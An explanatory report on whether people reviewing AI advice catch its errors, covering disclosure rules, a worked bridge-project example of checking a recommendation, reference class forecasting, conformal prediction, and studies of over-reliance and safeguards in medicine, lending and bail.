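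### A disclosure rule in doubt

A doctor can check what an AI adviser's advice is based on only if the supplier discloses it. Since January 2025, a US health-IT rule known as HTI-1 has required suppliers of certified health-record software to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, its training data and how the developer tested it. The rule doesn't set a minimum standard for accuracy, so a supplier whose testing was poor can still comply by disclosing it.

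In December 2025, the government proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to ease the burden on software developers. A hospital should check whether the proposal has taken effect before relying on the rule. Either way, it can require the same disclosures in its contract with the supplier. If the requirements are removed, suppliers that want the FDA's exemption would still have some reason to publish the information.

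### Does a person who can review advice do so?

All three sets of rules assume that a person who is able to review advice will do it well enough to catch errors. Regulators have good reasons to want this to work, since they can't test every tool in every hospital, and the reviewer may know something the adviser doesn't, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did. Review by someone who can reject the advice also gives patients and borrowers a person to appeal to.

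But the evidence is mixed even when nobody punishes disagreement. Wrong advice still misled many of the physicians in the Pakistani trial and the radiologists in the mammography experiments, though they worked under roughly the conditions the rules require.

Workload can make review a formality too. UnitedHealth says naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors. If each coordinator referred one case a day, each director would have about 16 to decide, or half an hour per case in an eight-hour day. At three referrals a day, the director would have about ten minutes per case. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that another insurer, Cigna, faces a lawsuit alleging that its software let doctors deny claims in batches at about one per second. If the allegation is true, doctors denied claims without reviewing them.

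In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 of these policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. He argues that the policies make matters worse, because a nominal human check lets agencies adopt faulty algorithms and then blame the employee when something goes wrong. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

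This puts the burden on the organisation, which also sets the targets and workloads. It would be expensive for a small clinic or lender, and an experiment could still miss the problem reported at naviHealth. A care coordinator who overrides bad estimates in a trial may stop when she returns to a job with a 1% target, so the trial would have to impose the same target.

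## Checking a single recommendation before acting on it

Even where nobody penalises disagreement, a user needs some way to decide which recommendations to question. It doesn't help much to know that an adviser is right nine times in ten, because the tenth case usually looks like the others on the screen. The following procedure is for a single decision:

1. Write down your own estimate before you see the advice.
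2. Restate the advice as an outcome, a period and an alternative action.
3. Verify the inputs.
4. Ask how many similar cases lie behind the advice, and how they ended.
5. Compare the advice with the base rate in a wider class of cases.
6. List the relevant facts that the adviser can't see.
7. Consult a source that doesn't share the adviser's data.
8. Accept the advice, adjust it, defer the decision or override.
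9. Record what you chose and why.

Few decisions justify all nine steps. The invented example below goes through each one, and a short calculation after it shows how much checking a decision warrants.

### A bridge with no way onto the site

A contractor is about to build a road bridge, which should take 30 months from approval to opening. Its AI adviser estimates a 15% risk of a long delay and recommends starting in March, as planned. However, the contractor has no access to the site yet because the owner of a neighbouring field hasn't agreed to let heavy vehicles cross it. The project manager expects an agreement by September.

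A user writes down her own estimate of the risk, 30%, before opening the software. This keeps her from anchoring on the software's estimate of 15% and lets her see later whether the advice changed her mind. Researchers have run trials on whether estimating first reduces over-reliance.

She then restates the advice. In this software, a "long delay" means opening more than 12 months late, and the only realistic alternative to a March start is a September start with a later opening date. The advice becomes: "If we start in March, there is a 15% chance that the bridge will open more than 12 months late. We could start in September instead." This wording makes it obvious that the adviser hasn't estimated the risk for a September start.

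The restatement also lets her compare the costs of starting in March and waiting until September. A long delay would cost the contractor about £1 million, and waiting would cost £150,000. If the risk of a long delay is 15%, eliminating it would save £150,000 on average, the same as the cost of waiting. Waiting can't eliminate all the risk, so if the 15% is right, the contractor should start in March.

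When she compares the inputs with the drawings, she finds that someone entered the length of the bridge in feet instead of metres. She corrects it and runs the software again, but the estimate stays at 15%. Checking the inputs takes little effort and can matter a lot. The hotline workers in Allegheny County could catch wrong scores partly because they could look up the correct values themselves.

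The 15% comes from 40 similar projects, of which 6 opened more than 12 months late. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 29%. She reads the files on the six late projects and finds that floods delayed four and design disputes delayed the other two. She also learns that all 40 had site access at the start, because their programme required it. The 40 projects therefore can't show what happens when a contractor starts without access.

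### Finding the base rate

For the next step, she can use reference class forecasting, a method from project planning. Planners usually estimate how long a project will take by adding up the time for each part, an approach the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the inside view. They argued in 1979 that this approach makes people too optimistic, and that planners should also take an outside view by looking at how similar past projects turned out. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) describes the method's first use in project management, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh.

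To use the method, the planner chooses a class of past projects, works out how far each one overran its estimate, and finds how often projects in the class overran by a given amount. Britain requires this method for new government transport projects. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) gives figures that anyone can use, which measure overruns from the approval of the full business case to the opening.

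| Type of project | Projects | Finished late | Median overrun | One in five overran by more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 6 in 10 | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 7 in 10 | 11% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 6 in 10 | 4% | 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 6 in 10 | 5% | 68% |
| Computer systems | 1,318 | 5 in 10 | 0% | 58% |

The typical bridge or tunnel opened nearly on time, but one in five overran by more than 40%. On a 30-month project, a 40% overrun is 12 months, so the base rate of a delay longer than that is about 20%. This figure is rough because it comes from only 54 projects, and few of the bridges and tunnels in the database are British. Still, it is close enough to the adviser's 15% that the manager has no reason yet to doubt the adviser.

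A base rate is most useful when the similar-case cohort is small. If $k$ of $n$ similar cases had the outcome and the base rate in the wider class is $b$, a simple way to combine them is

$$\frac{k + mb}{n + m}$$

where $m$ is the number of similar cases that the user thinks the base rate is worth. With $m = 20$, the 6 late projects out of 40 give (6 + 4)/60, or about 17%, so the base rate makes little difference. If 2 of only 4 similar projects had been late, the same formula would reduce 50% to 25%. The choice of $m$ is a judgement, and it should be smaller when the wider class is less like the case in question.

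Choosing the class is the harder problem. The contractor began 60 of the bridges in its archive without site access, and 30 of those opened more than 12 months late, a rate of 50% with a 95% interval of about 38% to 62%. The manager could therefore start from 15%, 20% or 50%, depending on which past projects she compares hers with.

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method and found no agreed way to choose the reference class. A broad class includes many projects unlike the new one, while a narrow class has too few for a steady estimate. In its guidance, the UK government considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough for meaningful insights. But if 6 of 30 were late, the interval for the risk of delay would run from about 10% to 37%. That range can expose a wildly optimistic plan but can't distinguish a 15% risk from a 25%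 one.

The evidence on accuracy is mostly favourable. For example, the method improved cost forecasts in a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey. But it made no improvement in a Danish case study, and in a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, it would have stopped some bad projects and also some that paid off. Cantarelli and colleagues report that it seems to beat other methods only when the past projects closely resemble the new one. Sponsors can also game it by submitting a lower first estimate when they know someone will raise it.

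Supporters of the method warn against "uniqueness bias", the belief that past projects don't apply because one's own is different. The warning is reasonable, since Erfani found that the risk registers of different American transport projects were very similar. The bridge manager also claims that her project is different, but she can point to 60 past projects that differ in the same way. If she had said only that the site felt unusual, she would have had no outside view to replace the adviser's.

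### What the adviser can't see

The manager now lists what she knows that could affect the delay. Her first draft has four items: the missing access, two offers the landowner has rejected, the river's history of floods, and a very good site team. She crosses out the floods because the adviser already uses flood records, and raising her estimate for them would count the same fact twice. She crosses out the team because the managers of late projects probably thought well of their teams too. The access problem and the rejected offers remain, and she can document both.

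She then asks a land agent who has negotiated access for other builders in the county. He says that agreements with this landowner usually take until late summer, and that crews who arrived earlier stood idle and then lost their places with subcontractors. His experience doesn't come from the contractor's database, so he can correct a mistake that a second program trained on the same 40 projects would repeat. If two sources are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 1% of cases. If they learned from the same records, both could be wrong in nearly 10%, so their agreement would be only weak evidence that they are right.

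The agent's account also helps with confounding. Projects without access may have been late for some other reason, such as difficult sites in crowded towns. The agent describes how the lack of access itself causes delay, which makes it more plausible that waiting would help.

### Making and recording the choice

The manager has four possible responses. She should accept the recommendation if the landowner has signed since she last asked, because her bridge would then resemble the 40 in the cohort. She should adjust it if the new facts change the number or the plan but not the main choice, for example by adding a month to the schedule. She should defer the decision if she will soon learn an important fact and waiting would do little harm. Deferring would be best if the landowner had promised an answer within a week. Otherwise, she has to decide whether to override the recommendation.

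Starting in March without access carries a 50% chance of a long delay costing £1 million, for an expected cost of £500,000. Starting in September with access cuts that chance to 15% but adds £150,000 for the wait, for an expected cost of £300,000. Waiting is £200,000 cheaper, so she overrides the recommendation.

The override holds even if the 50% is inexact. Waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 15 percentage points, and the risk in the two groups of past projects differs by 35 points. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 16 and 50 points, so luck is unlikely to reverse the decision. Confounding could reverse it if access accounts for less than half of the difference.

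Her record gives the date, her first estimate (30%), the adviser's (15%), her revised estimate (50%), the reason for the change, the evidence for it, and what would have changed her mind. The reason matters because the outcome alone can't show whether she chose well. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who acts on signs that usually mean melanoma, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. The decision was still right given what the doctor knew. Similarly, if work on the bridge starts in September and it opens on time, nobody will know whether it would have been late with a March start.

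### How much checking is worth its cost

Suppose that 10% of the adviser's recommendations for projects of this kind are wrong, that a check like the manager's would catch 60% of those errors, and that catching one saves £200,000. The check takes £1,500 of her time and the land agent's. Let $e$ be the chance of an error, $c$ the chance of catching it, $L$ the loss avoided and $K$ the cost of checking. The check is worthwhile if

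$$e \times c \times L > K$$

Here the left side is 0.10 × 0.60 × £200,000 = £12,000, eight times the cost. The break-even chance of error is

$$e = \frac{K}{c \times L} = \frac{1{,}500}{0.60 \times 200{,}000} = 1.25\%$$

The break-even figure is useful when nobody knows the adviser's error rate, because the manager only has to decide whether the rate is likely to be above 1.25%, not whether it is 5% or 15%. For a £2,000 loan, the same 10% and 60% would justify spending only £120 on a check.

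The rule leaves out the loss when a check leads the user to reject good advice. Suppose checking makes the manager wrongly reject 5% of correct recommendations, and each mistake costs £200,000. The expected loss is 0.90 × 0.05 × £200,000 = £9,000, which reduces the benefit of checking from £12,000 to £3,000. That is still more than the £1,500 price of the check, but it would not be if she wrongly rejected more than about 6% of correct recommendations.

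A user can save time by doing the quick steps first. In a few minutes, the manager verified the inputs and saw that all 40 projects had access, so she knew the call to the land agent was worth making.

### What a range or a warning guarantees

The manager could not tell from the interval of 7% to 29% that the rate for projects like hers might be 50%. The interval allows only for chance in a sample of 40 projects and assumes that the new project is of the same kind. With 4,000 projects that all had access, it would shrink to about 14% to 16%, but it would be no more relevant to a bridge without access. It is also a range for the share of such projects that are late, so it can't show whether a particular bridge will be late.

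Some advisers display an out-of-range warning when a new case differs too much from those they learned from. For example, the software can flag an 800-metre bridge if the longest in its records is 300 metres. The warning means the estimate is an extrapolation, which may still be right. The absence of a warning is harder to interpret, because the software can check only what it records. The contractor's database has no field for site access, so the adviser gave no warning. Simple range checks can also miss unusual combinations, such as a bridge of ordinary length on an ordinary type of soil when no past bridge of that length stood on that soil.

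Conformal prediction gives a range or a list of possible outcomes with a stated guarantee. Suppose the adviser predicts delays in months, and the developers want ranges that contain the true delay 90% of the time. They take 99 past projects that they didn't use for training, measure how far off each prediction was, and find the 90th smallest error. If that error is 8 months and the adviser predicts that a new bridge will be 3 months late, the range runs from 5 months early to 11 months late.

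This works because, if the new project is like the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90. That chance is the same for a poor adviser, which will just have larger errors and wider ranges. For a diagnosis, the same method produces a short list of possible diseases.

But the 90% is an average over many cases, and it holds only if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it could have appeared anywhere among them without changing the statistics. A bridge without access isn't exchangeable with 99 bridges that had it. Even when the cases are exchangeable, the ranges can be reliable for some groups and unreliable for others. If they contain the true delay for 95% of ordinary projects but only 45% of difficult ones, and one project in ten is difficult, the average is still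 90%. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe conformal ranges as "personalised". No method can guarantee 90% for each case without further assumptions. Developers can aim for 90% within groups they name in advance, but this takes more data.

A further problem arises when the user chooses between actions that each have their own range. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, point out that 90% coverage for each action separately doesn't ensure 90% coverage for the action the user picks. Suppose the range for a March start is wrong for 10% of projects and the range for a September start is wrong for a different 10%. A user will tend to choose whichever month has a range that is too optimistic, so in the worst case the chosen range would be wrong for 20% of projects. Zheng and Jin propose a way to build the ranges so that the guarantee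 applies to the chosen action, and they tested it in simulations and on data from an email-marketing experiment. A user whose software shows a range for each option should ask the supplier whether the guarantee applies to each option separately or to the option chosen.

### The case against overriding

In the 1940s, the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to predicting individuals' behavior from statistics. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. He was right if we know something else about that person, but if we don't, we will make the fewest mistakes over many such cases by relying on the 80% figure.

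Paul Meehl, another American psychologist, wrote a 1954 book comparing experts' judgement with simple formulas, in which he discussed when to override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that we should ignore the formula in this case, but he later warned that experts who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many. Most reasons for overriding an adviser are much weaker than a broken leg, which is easy to verify, almost always keeps people at home, and isn't included in the formula.

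The best evidence on this comes from bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large American city who see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant but often override it. The judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

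As in the New York bail study, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They used other judges' results to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 extra cases for every 1,000 people released. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% figure in the peer-reviewed version of the study.

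The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode it about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to lie in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and they jailed more low-risk people after hearing that a different defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. The researchers call their evidence on these causes suggestive.

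These results come from one city and depend on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released, although several alternative methods gave similar answers. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees, and another in which most departures from guidelines for a heart condition had no measurable justification. But they also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

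Hullman and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both sets of findings. A user can expect to beat a well-calibrated prediction only if they know something relevant that the adviser doesn't. A user with such knowledge may do worse by following even a perfectly calibrated prediction.

### When an override is justified

If a user can count past cases that share the missing fact, the decision is fairly easy. The bridge manager had 60 such cases and could compare their outcomes directly. Usually the user can't count such cases and has only a reason to doubt the recommendation.

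Let $a$ be the share of the adviser's recommendations that are right. Let $r_w$ be how often the user's reason for doubt is present when the advice is wrong, and $r_r$ how often it is present when the advice is right. Once the user has noticed the reason, the odds that the advice is wrong are

$$\frac{1-a}{a} \times \frac{r_w}{r_r}$$

If a correct override gains $G$ and a mistaken one loses $M$, overriding pays when these odds exceed $M/G$. Rearranging gives

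$$\frac{r_w}{r_r} > \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{M}{G}$$

Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time, and wrongly following its advice is as bad as wrongly overriding it. A reason for doubt then justifies overriding the advice only if it is more than nine times as common when the advice is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily meets this standard, but a bad feeling about a defendant probably doesn't.

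Even a user with real skill at spotting wrong recommendations can add errors by overriding every one she doubts. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and a loan officer doubts 60% of the wrong ones and only 20% of the right ones. She will doubt 6 wrong recommendations and 18 right ones. If she overrides all 24, she corrects 6 errors and makes 18 new ones, so the total rises from 10 to 22.

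If a correct override gains five times as much as a mistaken one loses, the required ratio falls from 9 to 1.8, and her doubts are strong enough to justify overriding the recommendation. Those stakes might apply to a simple precaution, such as asking for one more bank statement before approving a large loan.

When the stakes are equal, she can still use her doubts to decide which recommendations to check. Of the 24 she doubts, 6 are wrong (25%), compared with 4 of the 76 she doesn't doubt (about 5%). If she has time to check only a quarter of her cases, checking the doubtful ones could catch 6 of the 10 errors, whereas a random quarter would contain only two or three.

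## Measuring which safeguards help users catch wrong advice

The loan officer in the last example doubted 60% of the wrong recommendations and only 20% of the right ones. A real organisation doesn't know these figures for its own staff. It also can't assume that an explanation, a delay or a training course would improve them, so it has to measure what users do with right and wrong advice.

### How to measure reliance

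The user records a judgement without help, sees the advice, then records a final judgement. An analyst who knows the correct answers counts how often the user switched, separately for right and wrong advice.

Suppose a loan officer does this for 100 past loans, judging whether each borrower repaid.

| First judgement | Advice | Loans | Final judgement right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62 | 62 |
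| Wrong | Right | 28 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |
| All loans | | 100 | 87 |

Only the 36 loans on which she and the adviser disagreed tell us anything about reliance. They give the two rates introduced with the four-result table at the start, which von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, call relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

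$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{first judgement wrong, advice right}} = \frac{20}{28} \approx 71\%$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right judgements kept}}{\text{first judgement right, advice wrong}} = \frac{5}{8} \approx 63\%$$

Because the second rate comes from only eight loans, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. A good adviser makes so few mistakes that learning how users respond to them takes many cases, so researchers often plant errors.

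Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, describe some simpler measures, such as how often users switch to the advice, whether it is right or wrong. When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

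The doctor in the earlier anchoring example moved from 10% to 20% after seeing an estimate of 30%, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.5. To find out whether she was right to move, we would have to compare her first and final estimates with what happened to many patients.

Advice from a language model is harder to score because it can be partly right. One solution is to grade the user's whole final answer, as in the physician trials described below.

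### Why catching more errors can lower accuracy

The officer was right about 70 loans on her own and 87 with the adviser. The adviser alone was right about 90, so she would have done better by accepting every recommendation. She caught 5 of its 10 errors but rejected 8 of its 90 correct recommendations, which gave her 90 + 5 − 8 = 87.

Her way of working is still preferable if the errors she catches are expensive enough. Let $L$ be the cost of following a wrong recommendation and $M$ the cost of rejecting a right one. Reviewing the advice is better than accepting all of it when

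$$5L > 8M, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{L}{M} > 1.6$$

If the advice is that a scan shows no cancer, wrongly following it may mean a missed tumour, while wrongly rejecting it means an unnecessary second scan. The ratio is then probably far above 1.6. If both mistakes are about equally harmful, as they might be when sorting routine paperwork, the user should accept the advice.

The answer also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. The next table shows how many of 100 cases a user decides correctly if, like the officer, they catch half of the errors and reject about 9% of the correct advice.

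| Share of advice that is wrong | Correct if the user accepts everything | Correct if the user reviews the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 90 |
| 10% | 90 | 87 |
| 50% | 50 | 71 |

This user's scepticism adds 21 correct decisions in an experiment where the adviser is wrong in half of the cases, but removes about 8 when the adviser is wrong 2% of the time. Researchers who report only overall accuracy from such an experiment may therefore recommend a safeguard that makes decisions worse in practice.

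### Explanations

Many AI advisers explain each recommendation, which should help users notice bad reasoning, but the evidence that it does is mixed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people performed with an AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) examined 420 newer papers, all on generative AI, and reports that people gained more from an AI when it explained its answers. This result comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants, so it doesn't show that the explanations caused the gain.

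*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a randomised experiment. The researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

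| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis (last column of the table). Part of their advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason step by step. The results therefore give only weak support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct mistakes.

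The researchers tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the step-by-step format still did best. When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, its advantage was no longer significant. However, this also removed the cases where the format most affected the advice.

The radiologists given a list of five diagnoses followed the first one most of the time, even when it was wrong. A developer might expect such a list to reduce over-reliance, because doctors often use them to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may seem complete, so doctors stop looking for anything else. The size of the effect is uncertain because the first diagnosis was wrong in only 7 of the 20 cases. The radiologists also didn't record their own diagnosis first, so some who "followed"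 a wrong one may have made the same mistake independently.

The evidence on explanations may be mixed because they help only when they make the advice easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 731 people who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to check unaided, but made little difference when it was easy to check.

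The bridge manager's software listed the 40 similar projects, which let her discover within minutes that all of them had site access. If it had instead given her a paragraph explaining that "similar projects were usually on time", she couldn't have used it to check anything. A user can judge an explanation by asking what mistake it would expose and how long that would take.

### Deciding first, waiting and changing the order

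Another kind of safeguard slows the user down. The software can ask for a judgement before it shows the advice, hold the advice back for a while, or show it only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared all three designs with ordinary explanations in an online experiment with 199 people. The three designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking. The participants were not professionals, and the experiment doesn't show whether busy staff would still make a real first judgement after a month or just click something to reveal the advice.

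Deciding before seeing the advice can also increase under-reliance, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it against correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. Seeing advice first therefore has a benefit, even though it makes anchoring more likely.

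Whether users should see the advice before or after making their own judgement probably depends on whether they know more than the tool. Readers in the mammography pilot found more of the cancers the tool had missed when they worked without it, so their first judgements were worth protecting. A trainee who is right only half the time might do better by seeing the advice before choosing which tests to order.

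In 20 of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave an answer before seeing the advice in at least part of the study. Researchers need this first answer to calculate the two rates, but asking for it is also a safeguard. The results may therefore understate over-reliance in software that shows the advice as soon as a case opens. An organisation can check this by showing some users the advice immediately and asking others to decide first, then comparing how often each group's final answers are correct when the advice is wrong.

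### Showing the adviser's confidence

An adviser can also show users a confidence figure for each answer. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from this either. One likely reason is that a confidence figure is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and calibration alone doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose an adviser is right in 66 of 100 cases. If it shows "66% confident" every time, the figure can't help anyone decide which answers to reject. Now suppose it marks 40 answers as "sure", of which 38 are right, and 60 as "unsure", of which 28 are right. A user who is right 60% of the time on both kinds of case can accept the sure answers and use her own judgement for the rest. She will be right in 38 + 36 = 74 cases, compared with 66 for the adviser alone and 60 for her alone.

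*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this idea with several AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this separation with the AUROC, which would be 0.5 for the adviser that always shows 66% and about 0.76 for the one that marks its answers as sure or unsure. Participants were more likely to do better than both the AI and their own first judgements when the separation was better. Each 0.1 increase in AUROC added about 2 percentage points to their accuracy relative to the better of the two.

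A buyer should therefore ask for this measure as well as a calibration plot. Language models may score poorly on it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that these models can't reliably express uncertainty, and that their fluent, confident style makes errors hard to detect.

### The June 2026 trial of a traffic light

If a language model's own confidence is unreliable, other models might provide a better signal. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted as a preprint on 2 June 2026. It followed *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the 2025 trial in which planted errors lowered Pakistani physicians' scores by 14 points.

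In the new trial, 72 physicians with training in AI each diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each case. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, which sponsored the trial, the physicians worked under supervision in a single session of about 75 minutes and saw the cases in random order. The researchers prepared the recommendations in advance and showed every physician the same ones. The physicians didn't chat with the model, so their skill at writing questions couldn't affect the results.

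Half of the physicians saw only the recommendation. The other half also saw two additions:

- **An accuracy reminder.** The top of the panel showed how often ChatGPT is right on standard medical test questions, to remind the physician that it makes mistakes.
- **A coloured signal for each case.** Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but under 100%, and green only at 100%.

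Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the models rate a recommendation at 60%, 70% and 80%. The average is 70%, which is below 85%, so the physician sees a red signal. Even a green signal came with a standard warning about AI mistakes.

Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They gave marks for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points ($P$ = 0.016). The additions probably helped, but the effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

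The abstract gives one average for all six cases. This matters because the additions could have raised scores on the faulty cases while lowering them on the sound ones. If they had no effect on the sound cases, the gain on the faulty cases was about 15 points. If they lowered scores on the sound cases by 5 points, the gain on the faulty ones was about 20. Both would produce the same 7.6-point average in this trial, but they have different implications for a hospital whose adviser is wrong in 10% of cases:

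$$0.10 \times 15.2 + 0.90 \times 0 \approx +1.5 \text{ points}$$

$$0.10 \times 20.2 - 0.90 \times 5 \approx -2.5 \text{ points}$$

The planted errors may also have made the signal look better than it would be in practice. The researchers altered the recommendations themselves, so the three models were rating mistakes that they might never have made. Similar models may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1. If the raters shared a mistake, the physician could see an orange or green signal beside a wrong diagnosis.

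The trial also can't show which of the two additions worked, because the same physicians saw both. The reminder encourages general caution. The coloured signal provides new information, much like a second opinion, so the result doesn't show that the physicians became better at checking. A hospital with three models could instead use them to revise the recommendation before a doctor sees it, but the trial didn't compare the signal with that option.

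Despite these limits, this is among the better trials of a safeguard because it used professionals, randomisation, blind grading and a recent model. A follow-up should test each addition on its own, use the model's own mistakes, and report results separately for right and wrong advice.

### Practice on cases where the adviser fails

General training doesn't seem to be enough to protect users from wrong advice. The physicians in the 2025 trial had received it, and the planted errors still misled many of them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from a language model if they also receive training in AI. But that benefit is in overall performance, which doctors could improve just by accepting more of the correct advice.

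Letting users experience the adviser's failures is more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with people running a simulated industrial process with a diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. This fits the experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which only the students who saw the right answers learned to distrust a faulty chatbot.

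Such practice could make people distrust everything the adviser recommends. To avoid this, the practice cases should show the circumstances in which the adviser fails. Von Felten and colleagues gave 46 people an AI that classified illnesses as a cold, influenza or dengue fever from lists of symptoms. One version had learned from balanced data, and another from data with too many dengue cases. People came to rely on the balanced version more appropriately as they used it, but the skewed version disrupted this learning. The researchers had predicted this because right and wrong advice may be harder to tell apart when so much of it names the same disease.

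A lender could build practice cases from its silent trial. If the adviser had often underestimated the risk for self-employed borrowers, officers could judge both self-employed and salaried applicants, see the advice, and then learn who repaid. The training would aim to make officers more sceptical of the advice on self-employed applicants without making them reject good advice on salaried ones. There is little evidence on how long the effect of such training lasts. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for medical students, notes that few studies have evaluated automation bias at that stage of training.

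### Do people with an adviser beat the better of the two?

The officer with 87 correct judgements did better than she would have alone, but worse than the adviser. Research on people and AI often finds the same pattern. In a 2024 analysis of experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

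The result depended on who was better to begin with. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. When the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Two tasks from one set of experiments, with the same design and the same AI accuracy, show the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
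| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had no basis for deciding which advice to reject.

Part of the 0.23 shortfall may be due to chance, because the comparison uses whichever score was higher. But with only two scores to choose from, this effect is small, and it can't explain the large gap in cases where the AI was better.

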